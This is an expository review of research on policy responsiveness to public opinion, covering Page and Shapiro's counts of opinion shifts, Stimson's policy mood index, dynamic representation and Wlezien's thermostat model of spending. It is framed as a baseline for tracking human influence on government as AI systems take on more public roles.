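# Studies of how policy follows public opinion, and their use as a baseline for human influence as AI enters government

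## How studies measure whether policy follows opinion, beginning with Page and Shapiro

Studies of policy responsiveness try to determine whether policy would have been different if people had wanted something else. Much of this work concerns the United States, where survey data on policy go back to 1935, and it compares what people told pollsters with what the government did afterward. Some researchers fear that as AI systems take over more of the work of informing the public and running the state, public opinion will have less influence on policy. Detecting such a loss requires a measurement of how much influence public opinion had before, and these studies come closest to providing one.

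Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and influence*, a book on economic inequality and political power in America, describes three designs for studying whether policy follows opinion. Some researchers compare opinion in each state or congressional district with the votes of its representative, and they typically find strong correlations. These correlations are evidence about legislators rather than policy, since legislators can vote as their districts wish on bills that never become law. Other researchers take what the public wants at a given moment and check whether the government then does it. A third group follows opinion and policy over time, looking for changes in one that match changes in the other. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, used the simplest form of this over-time design, and their article is a good place to learn how the method works and where it can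 mislead.

### Responsiveness and congruence

People who say that a government "represents" the public may mean either of two things. Congruence is whether policy matches what the public, or a majority of it, wants, whatever the cause of the match. Responsiveness is how much policy changes when public preferences change. One equation holds both ideas, in a form that goes back to the political scientist Christopher Achen's work of 1978 on measuring representation:

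P = a + B·P* + e

Here P is the current level of policy and P* is the level the public prefers, on the same scale. Researchers usually take P* to be the median citizen's preferred level, with as many people wanting more than that as wanting less.

Suppose the policy is spending on a public service, in dollars per head. If a is 0, B is 1 and e is 0, the government spends what the public wants. The slope B is responsiveness. If B is 0.5, spending rises by $10 when the amount people want rises by $20. The constant a is a standing bias. If a is 10 and B is 1, the government spends $10 more than people want, whatever amount they want. The term e covers everything else that moves policy in a given year, such as a recession, a court ruling or a lobbying campaign. If a and B lead us to expect spending of $50 and the government spends $57, e is 7 for that year.

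Full congruence requires a to be 0, B to be 1 and e to be negligible, while responsiveness requires only that B be above zero. The two can diverge completely, as in these two invented countries.

| Year | Country A: public wants | Country A: government spends | Country B: public wants | Country B: government spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $59 | $60 | $40 | $70 |
| 2 | $61 | $60 | $45 | $75 |
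| 3 | $60 | $60 | $50 | $80 |
| 4 | $60 | $60 | $55 | $85 |

In country A, spending is always within a dollar of what people want, but B is zero because the government spends $60 regardless. It might be following an old statute or one minister's advice, and it would still spend $60 if the public came to want $40. In country B, the government spends $30 more than people want every year, but B is 1 because each dollar of change in their wishes changes spending by a dollar. Only country B's citizens can be said to influence spending, although country A's are surely more satisfied with it. A government could stop considering public opinion altogether and still look like country A as long as the public's wishes didn't change.

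B can be 1 even when e, the effect of outside events, is large. If those events push spending up or down by $20 a year, opinion explains only a small part of why policy moves, and a researcher needs many years of data to detect the slope. B can also exceed 1, in which case policy changes by more than people wanted, whether they wanted more spending or less.

All this assumes that someone has measured P*, but surveys seldom do. Pollsters ask whether people favor or oppose a stated policy, or whether the government should do more or less. A person who favors a minimum wage of $12 may prefer $15, or may think $10 is enough. Page and Shapiro (1988) sum up their research on American opinion in a working paper, *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*. They concede that favor-or-oppose answers reveal little or nothing about how people would rank several policies. Researchers therefore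 use a percentage of respondents in place of P*. Since that percentage and the measure of policy, in dollars or statutes, have different units, the constant a no longer measures bias, and a slope of 1 no longer means that people get all the change they asked for. Researchers can still tell whether the slope differs from zero, and they can compare slopes between periods if the survey questions and the measure of policy stay the same.

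### Why policy might follow opinion at all

Page and Shapiro's 1988 paper reviews the main mechanisms in democratic theory that could make policy follow opinion. In the spatial models of Harold Hotelling (1929) and Anthony Downs (1957), policy follows what voters say they want because two parties compete for votes along a line from left to right. A party that stands away from the median voter loses to one that stands closer, so both converge on the median and have to move when it moves.

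A less demanding theory relies on officials' fear of losing the next election. Voters need only re-elect officials when times are good and throw them out when times are bad. Officials who want to keep their jobs will then try to work out which policies people will approve of by election day, which may differ from what people tell a pollster today. Policy could lag opinion by several years, or ignore a passing enthusiasm that officials expect voters to regret, and voters would still be roughly in charge.

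Elections can also change policy by replacing the people in office. If voters move left and elect legislators who were always on the left, policy moves left even if no politician changes his mind. All of these routes produce a positive B, so researchers cannot distinguish them by regressing policy on opinion. They do not need to distinguish them to study whether people's wishes make a difference.

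### Opinion shifts as evidence

The clean way to estimate B would be to change what a nation wants and observe how its government responds, but nobody can do that. Researchers can instead compare places. States whose residents want more welfare spending do tend to have more of it, but those states also differ from others in wealth, history and party organization, and people who have lived for decades under a generous program may have come to like it. So researchers study whether policy changes after opinion changes within one country or state. Whatever stayed the same over the period, such as the constitution or the region's history, cannot explain a change in policy.

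This rules out some rival explanations but not others. Whatever changed public opinion may also have influenced the government directly. Page and Shapiro report, for example, that fewer Americans favor spending on discretionary items like the space program during a recession. A recession also cuts tax revenue. If Congress then trims the space budget, policy has moved with opinion, but Congress might have made the same cut even if opinion had not changed.

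How much researchers can learn from a shift in opinion depends on its size, its range, and the time horizon. Size is how far opinion moved, usually measured in percentage points. Range is which issues, groups of people, and levels of support the shift covered. A rise from 70 to 80 percent in favor of a program shows how a government responds when a popular program becomes more popular, but it is little evidence of what a government does when support falls from 55 to 45 percent and the majority changes sides. The time horizon is how long policy had to follow. A legislature that has done nothing a year after a shift may be ignoring the public or still drafting a bill.

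The 1988 paper has the most useful figures on the size of opinion changes. By then Page and Shapiro had collected 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked national samples more than once, in identical words, between 1935 and the late 1980s. They counted a change only if it reached 6 percentage points, because polls will differ by chance even when public opinion stays the same. (Two simple random samples of 1,000 people, drawn from an evenly divided public, differ by more than about 4.4 points one time in twenty, and real polls are less precise.) Opinion never moved by as much as 6 points on 58 percent of the questions. There were 556 significant changes on the rest, and 44 percent of these were smaller than 10 points. Changes as large as 20 or 30 points made up 13 percent, or about 72 in half a century of polling, and they usually took many years.

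Public opinion also seldom fluctuated. Page and Shapiro's test for fluctuation was whether opinion moved significantly one way and then back the other way in the space of two years, or changed at least three times in four. They found it in 31 of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to reveal it.

Poll percentages are steady enough to be usable measures of public opinion, even though individual respondents often give different answers to the same question a few months apart. The political scientist Philip Converse inferred from such changes in 1964 that many respondents had no real opinion to report. Page and Shapiro argue that random errors by individuals cancel out in a large sample. In a separate analysis of 80 policy questions that pollsters repeated after a few weeks or months, the level of opinion in the first survey accounted for 85 percent of the variation between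 questions in the second. With news coverage held constant, one extra point of support in the first survey was associated with 0.97 of a point in the second. Given this stability, a movement of 10 points is a substantial change.

The steadiness of opinion makes B harder to determine, because where opinion never changed, no one can observe what the government would have done if it had.

### What Page and Shapiro compared

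The 1983 article covers the United States from 1935 to 1979 and uses an earlier stage of the same collection of surveys. Page and Shapiro looked for questions that pollsters had asked in the same words at two dates, and kept those where the percentages differed by more than sampling error could explain. They then compared the government policy each question was about before and after the change in opinion, and recorded whether it moved in the same direction as opinion, in the opposite direction, or not at all. In an example Gilens uses, if support for spending on space exploration declined over some period, the question is whether actual spending on the space program declined too.

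For each opinion shift, policy moved in the same direction, moved in the opposite direction, or did not change. Page and Shapiro call the same-direction cases "congruent", a different use of the word from the one above. Such a case is evidence of responsiveness, but it does not mean that the public ended up with the policy it wanted.

Page and Shapiro report considerable agreement between changes in preferences and changes in policy. The agreement was closest when the opinion change was large, when it was stable, and when the issue was salient, meaning that the public was paying attention to it. Gilens, summarizing the article three decades later, likewise calls the levels of agreement fairly high. Wikisum's *Page and Shapiro* is a weak source, an archived set of graduate-student notes with no named author. According to these notes, policy changed after more than half of the opinion shifts,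 the pattern held across issue areas, and an issue was considered more salient when fewer people answered "don't know".

Later writers most often cite the finding that policy matches opinion more closely when the shift in opinion is larger. Governments may respond to large shifts and ignore small ones, but sampling error and differences in time could also explain some of the pattern. The smallest shifts that pass a threshold are the most likely to be sampling errors, in which case there was no real change for policy to follow. The largest shifts, as the 1988 figures show, were mostly slow. A legislature facing a 25-point change that built up over fifteen years has had fifteen years to act, while one facing a 7-point change between two polls may have had a few months. Because larger shifts also tended to take longer, the closer match cannot all be attributed to size.

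Counting how often policy and opinion move in the same direction is also difficult to interpret when opinion is unstable. If support for a policy rises and then falls back, a government that waited has arguably done what the public wanted in the end, but this method counts the case as a failure to follow opinion.

### Reading a count of matching directions

The share of cases in which policy follows opinion depends heavily on which cases are counted. Suppose a researcher finds 100 shifts in opinion, after which policy moved the same way 40 times, moved the opposite way 20 times and stayed put 40 times. Policy followed opinion in 40 percent of all cases, but in 67 percent of the 60 cases in which policy moved. Both figures are correct, and a reader who sees only one could misjudge what the other count would show.

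Whether to count cases in which policy did not change depends on why it stayed the same. In some, the government refused to do what the public wanted. In others, it already had the policy that people were coming to support. In still others, the structure of government made change difficult. Page and Shapiro mention the many veto points in American national government and the special position of the status quo, which prevails when nobody can agree. Leaving out all the unchanged cases overstates the government's responsiveness, since failing to act is the most common way to disregard the public, but it is too harsh to count every one as a failure.

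The 67 percent also has to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. That is one half if policy moves at random, but it is higher when opinion and policy both drift in the same direction. Suppose that 80 percent of opinion shifts and 80 percent of policy changes in some period are liberal, with no connection between them. The two will then agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for the liberal pairs plus 0.2 × 0.2 for the conservative ones). A long postwar trend toward, say, wider civil rights could therefore produce many matches even if legislators never looked at a poll. A regression slope addresses this problem by measuring whether policy moves differently when opinion moves differently.

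This design also records only the direction of policy change. A 30-point swing in opinion followed by a token amendment counts the same as one followed by the repeal of a law. The result is the share of opinion shifts after which policy moved in the same direction, which gives the sign of B but not its size. Later studies set out to estimate the size.

Results from the same decades show how much the choice of study design matters. According to Gilens, the political scientist Alan Monroe took what the public said it wanted at a given time, whether or not opinion had changed, and checked whether policy then changed accordingly. For example, if people said they wanted to cut the space budget, the test would be whether spending fell in the following years. Monroe found only modest consistency between what people wanted and what followed in the 1960s and 1970s, and less in the 1980s and 1990s.

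Monroe's finding does not necessarily contradict Page and Shapiro's. If support for cutting the space budget falls from 80 to 65 percent and the government responds by raising the budget a little, Page and Shapiro would count a match, because opinion and policy both moved toward more spending. Monroe would count a miss, because a majority still wants a cut. His question is closer to congruence and theirs is closer to responsiveness, and a political system can do tolerably on one while doing badly on the other. Like Page and Shapiro, Monroe found a better match on the issues that the public considered more important.

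### Who chose the issues

The most damaging objection to the 1983 article is that its sample favors salient issues. Its cases are questions that pollsters chose to ask more than once. Pollsters write questions about what is in the news, and they repeat a question when the subject stays in the news. They never ask about most of what a government decides. Since Page and Shapiro found that policy follows opinion more closely on salient issues, their sample will make the government look more responsive than it is overall.

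The sociologist Paul Burstein designed a study to address this objection in a 2014 book. He used the policy proposal as his unit of study and drew proposals at random, so that neither pollsters nor interest groups nor his own judgment decided which issues were included. In this sample, opinion did not influence policy on every issue, and where it did, it did not fully determine the outcome. But a random sample can include proposals that no pollster ever asked about. For these there is no measured opinion to compare with policy, and the public may have none. It is hard to say what it would mean for the government to respond on such issues, and a critic of Page and Shapiro cannot simply count them all as failures.

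The 1983 finding applies to issues that were prominent enough to be polled repeatedly and on which opinion changed. These issues are only part of what American government deals with, though they include much of what people argue about at elections.

### Whether opinion moved first

Opinion and policy would also move in the same direction if policy influenced opinion. After a government changes its policy, support can rise as people get used to it or listen to the officials who defend it. Page and Shapiro therefore examined whether opinion or policy changed first. They concluded that opinion is often a "proximate cause" of policy, and that it affects policy more than policy affects opinion. But they urged caution about concluding that democratic responsiveness pervades American politics.

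The word "proximate" leaves room for earlier causes. Page and Shapiro checked whether enacted policy came before the shift in opinion but, according to Wikisum, did not adequately check for what politicians do before a policy is enacted. A president who wants a bill passed may spend a year making speeches for it. If opinion then shifts and the bill passes, opinion appears to have come first, even though the president started the sequence. This criticism draws on Page and Shapiro's own 1987 argument that presidents, among others, can change what the public thinks. By 1988 they were reporting that statements by news commentators and supposedly nonpartisan experts were associated with very large changes in collective opinion, and that popular presidents moved it too. In their example, when editorials and arms-control experts said that SALT II, a proposed arms treaty with the Soviet Union, would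 help the Soviets gain missile superiority, the public tended to turn against it.

How far this undermines the 1983 result depends on what the president would have done if the speeches had failed to persuade the public. If he would have dropped the bill, the public could have blocked it, and policy would still have been different had people wanted something else. If he would have pushed the bill through anyway, the speeches only made the result look popular. Polls and statutes come in the same order in both cases, so their timing cannot show which case is true.

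## Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson: national policy and the public's liberal or conservative mood

Page and Shapiro's counts show how often policy moved in the same direction as opinion, but not how far it moved. The political scientists James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson set out to estimate the size of the response. They studied whether American government as a whole becomes more liberal or more conservative after the public does, rather than matching each policy with its own survey question. They called this pattern, in which policy follows changes in public opinion, dynamic representation.

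To study how policy follows public opinion, Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson needed one measure of what the public wanted, going back to the 1950s, but pollsters had kept changing their questions. Stimson had built such a measure, called policy mood, which tracks how liberal or conservative the American public is on domestic policy.

### How Stimson measures policy mood

The measure of public mood uses nearly every available poll on domestic policy. Stimson and Coggins report in *Policy Moods* that the database holds nearly 400 survey questions, which pollsters have asked almost 8,000 times over 70 years. Each question has been asked about 20 times on average, so most are missing in most years. Simply averaging each year's answers would be misleading, since pollsters might ask about popular programs one year and unpopular ones the next. Stimson avoids this by comparing answers to each question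 only with answers to the same question at other dates.

Stimson first turns the answers to each question into a liberal share. In Mother Jones' *James Stimson Answers My Questions About the Stimson Mood Index* (2019), he uses an invented example about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In it, 26 percent strongly support the law, 24 percent support it, 10 percent are neutral, 20 percent oppose it and 20 percent strongly oppose it. Stimson counts supporters as liberal, opponents as conservative and the neutral group as neither. The liberal share is 56 percent, because 50 of the 90 percent who took a side gave a liberal answer. A person who moves from support to strong support does not change this figure, so a more liberal mood means that more people are giving liberal answers, and the index does not measure how strongly they feel.

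The next step is to compare years. Suppose that between the first year and the second, support for policy A rises from 50 to 55 percent and support for policy B rises from 40 to 42 percent. The ratios of the second year to the first are 1.10 and 1.05, which average 1.075. If the index was 50 in the first year, it is 50 × 1.075, or 53.75, in the second.

Suppose pollsters drop question A in the third year but repeat B and another second-year question, C. Support for B stays at 42 percent and support for C falls from 60 to 57. The ratios of third-year to second-year support are 1.00 and 0.95, which average 0.975, so the index falls to 52.4. A plain average of the percentages for A and B in the second year and for B and C in the third would have risen from 48.5 to 49.5, although the public did not become more liberal on either repeated question. Wikisum's *Stimson*, another set of anonymous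 student notes, describes Stimson's 1991 book on mood as linking overlapping sets of questions in the same way.

The full algorithm also weights each question by its validity, Stimson's term for how closely its answers move with those to the other questions. If A had three times the weight of B, the average ratio between the first two years would be 1.0875 and the index would reach 54.4 instead of 53.75. A question can have high validity even if the liberal answer never gets a majority. Gallup asks people whether their federal income taxes are too high, too low or about right. A majority says "too high" and hardly anyone says "too low", but the share who say "about right" rises and falls with liberal answers on other subjects. Stimson uses that movement and ignores the conservative majority. He also publishes a standard error for each annual value, so users can tell a real change in mood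 from noise in the polls.

Mood was 69 in 2018, which means that on the typical question that year, after weighting, about 69 percent chose the liberal side and 31 percent the conservative side. This does not mean that 69 percent of Americans were liberals. The level of the index depends partly on what pollsters choose to ask. Changes in the index are more informative than its level.

### How far and how fast mood has moved

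Stimson's latest mood series covers 1952 to 2024. He updated it in July 2025 on *Data*, the downloads page of his website. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Policy Mood Dataset Updated* (2019) reports that the annual value for 2018 was the most liberal until then, slightly more liberal than the value for 1961. At the conservative end, the public in 2012 was about as conservative as in 1980 and 1952, according to Good Authority, a political science website.

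These dates show roughly how fast the public's mood moves. It went from one end of its postwar range to the other in nine years (1952 to 1961), took nineteen years to come back, and crossed the range again in six (2012 to 2018). Choosing the extreme years probably exaggerates the swings, because a year can look extreme partly through estimation error. Stimson's estimates for two-year periods show the same leftward movement but do not put 2018 as far to the left. A single year's change is usually weak evidence of a real shift. The conservative move from 2011 to 2012, for example, was too small to distinguish from error.

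Mood has always come back from these extremes. Erikson (2012), in *Public Opinion at the Macro Level*, describes it as oscillating around its average, usually moving against the president's party. It became more liberal during Ronald Reagan's eight years and more conservative during Bill Clinton's; Richard Nixon's presidency was the exception. Erikson's explanation is that presidents win office when mood favors them, then pass much of what their supporters wanted, which reduces the demand for more. Christopher Wlezien compared this feedback to a thermostat. So no one has seen how American government would respond if the public moved well outside this range, or went to one end and stayed there for a generation.

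Erikson argues that when aggregate opinion changes, the people who changed their minds are typically informed voters, while those who don't follow the news keep their views. A government that responds to the public's mood may therefore be responding mostly to voters who follow the news.

### Two ways for mood to reach policy

In *Dynamic Representation*, Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1995) treat policy as the many different acts of officials, including unelected ones. They built several indicators of policy activity for each of four institutions: the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court. They then tested whether policy became more liberal or conservative after changes in the public's mood, both in each institution and in government as a whole.

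They also wanted to know how much of mood's effect comes from replacement, when voters elect different officials, and how much from what they call "rational anticipation", when sitting officials adjust with the next election in mind.

A regression of policy on mood alone cannot separate these two channels, so Stimson and colleagues modeled policy as a joint function of both. A simplified version needs two equations:

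Democratic seats = c + d × earlier mood + other influences on elections

Policy = a + b × Democratic seats + k × earlier mood + other influences on policy

The effect of replacement is d × b, where d is the change in seats for each one-point change in mood and b is the change in policy for each one-point change in seats. The effect of anticipation is k, the change in policy when mood changes by one point and the party balance stays the same. In an example with invented values, d is 0.5, b is 0.8 and k is 0.3. A one-point liberal shift in mood then gives the Democrats an extra half-point of seats, which makes policy 0.4 points more liberal. Sitting officials also adjust to the new mood, which adds 0.3 points, for a total of 0.7.

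This only works if the party balance sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to mood. Otherwise liberal moods and Democratic majorities would always occur together, and a regression couldn't separate their effects. But Erikson reports that mood is almost uncorrelated over time with how Americans divide between the two parties. Party loyalties shift with the economy and with how well presidents perform, so Democrats can do well when the public isn't especially liberal.

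Stimson and colleagues found that policy responded to changes in mood in each of the four institutions and in government as a whole. The institutions differed in how much they responded and through which channel, as one would expect from the Constitution. Every House member faces the voters every two years. Only a third of the Senate does, so a liberal mood has to last through three elections before it can reach every seat, and a senator with five years left can wait for it to pass. Presidents face one re-election at most. Justices face none, and voters can replace them only indirectly, by electing the presidents and senators who fill vacancies. If sitting justices adjust to mood at all, they must have a reason other than re-election, such as concern about whether other officials will carry out an unpopular ruling.

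The evidence for how the effect divides between the channels is weaker than the evidence that policy follows mood. The seat counts measure only members' party. If a liberal Democrat retires and a more liberal Democrat wins the seat, the voters have replaced an official, but the equations attribute any difference between their votes to anticipation. The coefficient k also includes the effect of any event that moves officials and the public together, as a recession can.

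The two effects can also substitute for each other. If officials adjusted fully to every change in mood, voters would have no policy reason to replace them, and d would fall toward zero even though voters had just as much influence as before. Officials may be adjusting because they fear losing, so a small replacement effect doesn't show that elections have stopped mattering.

Elections can also magnify a small change in opinion. In 2010 Republicans took control of the House after the national vote shifted by 8 percentage points from 2008. Erikson notes that a change by about one voter in twelve would have been enough for a major shift in control. A small movement can change who sets the agenda if the country is closely divided, but it might change nothing if one party has a large lead.

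### From votes to laws

The three researchers' 2002 book, *The Macro Polity*, counts laws. This answers a possible objection to their 1995 article, that votes in Congress are not yet policy.

They started from the political scientist David Mayhew's list of important laws. For each two-year Congress from 1953–54 to 1995–96, they subtracted the number of important conservative laws from the number of important liberal ones. On average, a Congress passed about five more liberal laws than conservative ones. Erikson treats policy as the accumulation of these laws, so the figure for one Congress is the change in policy during those two years. He treats mood as the demand for such change, which makes it closer to a relative preference (whether the public wants more or less than it has) than to the preferred level P* in the equation for responsiveness.

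Erikson reports that each percentage point of change in mood eventually produces about three major laws. A five-point liberal shift would produce about 15, as much as the net liberal output of three average Congresses. He measures the delay by comparing the laws of each presidential term with mood during the term before, and finds a strong relationship. This implies that opinion during Clinton's second term helps explain the laws of George W. Bush's first, and that measuring the response after one year would miss most of it.

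Mood affects the laws index both by changing which party holds the presidency and Congress and directly, with an effect that remains when the party balance is held constant. According to Erikson, the direct effect requires politicians who want to stay in office and a crucial segment of the electorate that pays attention to what Congress does. If either were missing, officials could ignore the public between elections, and voters could only choose between the parties. His evidence that some voters pay attention is that mood turns more conservative after Congress passes liberal laws and more liberal after it passes conservative ones.

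Counting laws has its own limitations. Every law on the list counts as one, so a national health program counts as much as a far smaller law that barely qualified as important. The index also omits bills that Congress blocks. If a conservative public elects a Congress that blocks every liberal bill and repeals nothing, the index is zero, the same as for a Congress that passed four major laws in each direction. The slope is measured in laws per point of mood, so it cannot show whether three laws are as much change as people wanted.

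Erikson speculates that when mood is at its historical average, the median voter wants policy to move neither left nor right. This is also hard to reconcile with the average of plus five, which means that Congress passes five more liberal than conservative laws in an average two years. Perhaps the amount of government that people want has been growing all along and Congress has kept pace. Or important laws may tend to be liberal because creating a program requires a major law more often than restraining one does. The slope of three laws per point would be the same either way, but public opinion would explain the steady growth in liberal laws only in the first case.

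### Issues that the index hides

A single measure of opinion on all domestic policy is useful only if opinions on different issues move together. If Americans became more liberal on health care and more conservative on crime, mood could stay level even though the public wanted two large changes. Congress could then make neither change, and a regression of policy on mood would not show that it had ignored the public.

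Stimson (2012), in *On the Meaning & Measurement of Mood*, tested how many separate dimensions the survey questions contain. He found two, economic and cultural, but they were very highly correlated, so one number loses little of the general movement between left and right. This supports using one number for the issues that make up most of the index. It is weaker evidence for issues where opinion moves independently, because questions about them get little weight. Stimson publishes a separate series for opinion on abortion.

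Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, broke the overall index into 66 moods for specific policies. On issues where the parties regularly take opposite sides, opinion reacts against policy, as overall mood does. It does not do so on nonpartisan issues, or on issues where opinion changes in absolute terms and not just relative to current policy. The overall index therefore probably describes opinion on issues that have long divided the parties better than it describes opinion on other issues.

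There is still a good argument for a single index. Most citizens don't know the details of the bills before Congress, but they can say whether government is doing too much or too little. If officials also think about the public in these general terms, mood is the right thing to compare with their behavior, even when no one has polled a particular bill. The selection problem in Page and Shapiro's study is also reduced, because the laws index doesn't require a separate poll on each law, although pollsters still decide which questions go into mood.

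The measure of public mood averages over people as well as issues. Erikson acknowledges that even when policy follows opinion, we still have to ask whose opinion has the most influence. Gilens and Page later argued that the apparent influence of ordinary citizens is spurious once the analysis includes the preferences of the affluent.

### How much a few swings can show

The annual values for mood go back to 1952, but each is close to the one before, so evidence about responsiveness comes from the swings, which are few. *The Macro Polity* covers 1952 to 1996, when there were about four large shifts: left until 1961, right until 1980, left again under Reagan and right under Clinton. The laws index covers 22 Congresses, and the comparison of laws with mood in the previous presidential term has at most 13 data points, even after Erikson extends it to 2004.

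Another result from the book shows that a model based on so few cases can fit less well once more are added. The three researchers explained the vote in presidential elections with mood, the balance of party loyalties and the average position of the two party platforms. Over the twelve elections from 1952 to 1996, these factors accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the vote. When Erikson added the next three elections, the figure fell to 70 percent, though all three factors still mattered.

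Erikson extended the analysis of laws in the same way, with a similar result. Under George W. Bush, laws became considerably more conservative than changes in mood would have predicted. Erikson calls this a notable exception and argues that demand for liberal policy built up as a result, which arguably contributed to Barack Obama's election in 2008. If so, voters waited up to eight years for a correction. A researcher looking at those years alone could easily have concluded that American policy no longer followed opinion. One solution is to study more cases, as Caughey and Warshaw later did by making similar estimates for the fifty states.

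Although the series is short, it is less open to two of the objections to Page and Shapiro's work. A shared long-term trend cannot explain the match between mood and policy, because mood swings back and forth. Laws also probably do not create the match by winning people over, since the public becomes more conservative after liberal laws pass.

That feedback creates another difficulty. Suppose the parties alternate in the White House every eight years, only because voters tire of whoever is in power. Democrats pass liberal laws, and the public turns conservative. Republicans then take over and pass conservative laws, and the public turns liberal in time for the next Democrat. Each party's laws would follow a mood that favored them, and a chart comparing laws with the public's mood four years earlier would show a strong positive relationship, even though mood had no influence on the voters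 or the politicians.

Two of Erikson's findings count against this account. Mood helps to predict election results even when he controls for other influences on the vote, so voters are not merely tired of the party in power. Mood also predicts laws when the party balance stays the same, which turn-taking between the parties doesn't explain. The second finding is harder to establish with 22 Congresses, because only Congresses with a similar party balance but different moods provide evidence about it.

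## Wlezien: public demand as a thermostat for spending

Americans tend to want less liberal policy after Congress passes liberal laws, so policy influences opinion as well as being influenced by it. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien built a model of this two-way relationship and tested it on government budgets. Budgets suit this test because they measure policy in dollars every year, and because pollsters have asked Americans since 1973 whether the government spends too much or too little on particular programs.

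In Wlezien's model, the public acts like a thermostat, which signals for heat while the room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. People call for more spending while officials provide less than they want, and they stop when officials provide enough.

### The model in two equations

The public's demand is the difference between what it wants and what it has:

R_t = P*_t − P_t

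The subscript t is the year, and P* and P are again the preferred and actual levels, here of spending. R, the relative preference, is positive when people want more spending and negative when they want less. It rises if people come to want more or if the government cuts spending.

Officials then change spending in response to demand:

ΔP_t = c + g·R_{t−1} + h·Z_{t−1} + u_t

ΔP_t is the change in spending from last year to this year. It depends on last year's demand, R_{t−1}, because legislators make most budget decisions in the year before the money becomes available. The coefficient g is the change in spending per unit of demand, and it should be positive if the government responds to the public. Z is the party in government, 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans. If Democrats spend more on social programs and less on defense, the coefficient h is positive for social programs and negative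 for defense. The constant c is the change in spending when demand is zero and Republicans govern, and it can have either sign. The term u covers everything else that affects spending, such as a war.

Suppose c, h and u are all zero and spending is 100, exactly what people want. P* then rises to 110. If g is 0.5, the government closes half the gap each year, so spending rises to 105 and then to 107.5, while R falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5. The table compares this government with two that respond less.

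| Years since P* rose | R if government closes half the gap each year | R if it closes a tenth | R if it ignores demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 10 |

A pollster who arrives in the first country in year 4 will find almost no demand for more spending, because the government has already increased it. Weak demand can therefore mean either that the government responded strongly or that people never wanted more, and a researcher needs earlier surveys and budgets to tell which. Strong demand that lasts for years is easier to interpret, since it suggests that the government is responding slowly or not at all.

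The example also shows that estimates of responsiveness depend on the time horizon. If the government closes half the gap each year, it makes 50 percent of the desired change after one year and 88 percent after three. If it closes a tenth of the gap each year, it makes only 27 percent of the change after three years. Policy would eventually match opinion at either rate, so g measures how fast policy follows opinion.

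The party in government can keep spending above or below what the public wants, but only by a limited amount. If a party adds 2 to spending every year for its own reasons and g is 0.5, spending settles 4 above the preferred level. At that level, public demand for cuts lowers spending by 2 a year, which cancels the party's increase. If the government were less responsive, with a lower g, the gap would be larger.

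### American budgets from 1977 to 1991

In *The Public as Thermostat*, Wlezien (1995) tested the public's side of the model. His opinion data come mainly from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey that asks whether "we" are spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various programs. He measured demand as net support, the percentage who say "too little" minus the percentage who say "too much". Depending on the program and year, a quarter to a half of respondents chose "about the right amount".

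Wlezien measured policy by inflation-adjusted appropriations, the money that Congress authorizes agencies to commit. He limited the analysis to 1977–91 because comparable figures for the social programs were available only for those years. He then asked whether net support fell in years when appropriations rose.

Net support would also change if people came to want more or less spending. No survey measures this preferred level, P*, directly, so Wlezien used stand-ins. For defense, he used the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it. For social programs, he used people's expectations about business conditions, because earlier research had found that Americans become more liberal when they are optimistic about the economy.

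The public reacted strongly to defense spending. With feelings about the Soviet Union held constant, a 1 percent rise in defense appropriations lowered net support for more defense spending by 2.7 points, with a standard error of 0.4. This estimate is based on only fifteen years of data, dominated by one large military buildup. But when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the biggest increases, the effect was still 2.5 points.

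He found little sign that people followed the budgets of individual social programs. Of the five he studied (big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare), only welfare showed a statistically significant effect of a program's appropriations on demand for that program. People did react to total appropriations for the five programs. A 1 percent rise in the total lowered net support for each program by about 0.18 points. Wlezien's explanation is that people learn general facts from the news, such as that President Reagan cut social programs, but few details about each program. Better-educated people reacted more to social appropriations, while people at all levels of education reacted similarly to defense appropriations.

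People also trade off defense spending against social spending. When the Soviet threat made Americans want more defense spending, they wanted less social spending. Economic optimism made them want more social spending without reducing their demand for defense.

Wlezien also finds that net support would have kept rising if appropriations and the stand-ins for P* had stayed constant. He calculates that real appropriations had to grow by about 4 percent a year for defense and 8 percent for social programs to keep net support steady. This supports one explanation for the steady growth in liberal laws in Erikson's data, that Congress has kept pace with a public that wants more government. But the survey question doesn't mention taxes, so the answers probably overstate how much growth people would have accepted.

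The model did not work well for crime, foreign aid or space exploration. People may have reacted to spending on crime, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on. Wlezien suggests that people pay less attention to these budgets because they care less about them. The reaction he found on defense therefore can't be taken as typical of everything government does.

Survey timing matters in real studies too. The political scientists Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett combined each year's polls into one figure and concluded in 1992 that the public did not adjust its demand for defense spending to policy. Wlezien points out that most of the public's reaction appears in December polls, soon after Congress decides on the appropriation. Combining polls from before and after the decision hides the reaction and, he argues, makes the government look more responsive than it was.

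### Why the reaction is evidence in its own right

The 1995 regressions show how people react to budgets but leave open whether officials respond to people. They still matter for a study of public influence. Wlezien (1996) argues in *Dynamics of Representation* that representation depends on the public noticing policy decisions and responding to them. Suppose 60 percent of respondents always said the government spent too little on health, whether it had just doubled the budget or halved it. Officials who wanted to follow public opinion could not learn from the polls whether their last increase had been enough. Officials who did not want to follow it could cut the budget without voters punishing them, because voters would not notice the cut.

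The final chapter of *Degrees of Democracy*, which Wlezien later wrote with Stuart Soroka, explains that to respond this way, people need only be able to tell whether policy has gone "too far" or "not far enough". They don't have to know the size of the defense budget or have an exact figure in mind. Not everyone has to pay attention either, provided that a substantial part of the public does.

In the 1995 data, people reacted to appropriations but showed no separate reaction to the spending that followed. They must have learned about the decisions from the news or from each other, since the money had not yet reached their towns. Soroka and Wlezien have since studied news coverage and, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with them, *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), found that television and newspapers give a good signal of the direction of national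 policy. They also found that the public as a whole responds, including people who are not especially well informed. If AI systems began to give people inaccurate accounts of what government was doing, this reaction could weaken before officials changed how they treat public opinion.

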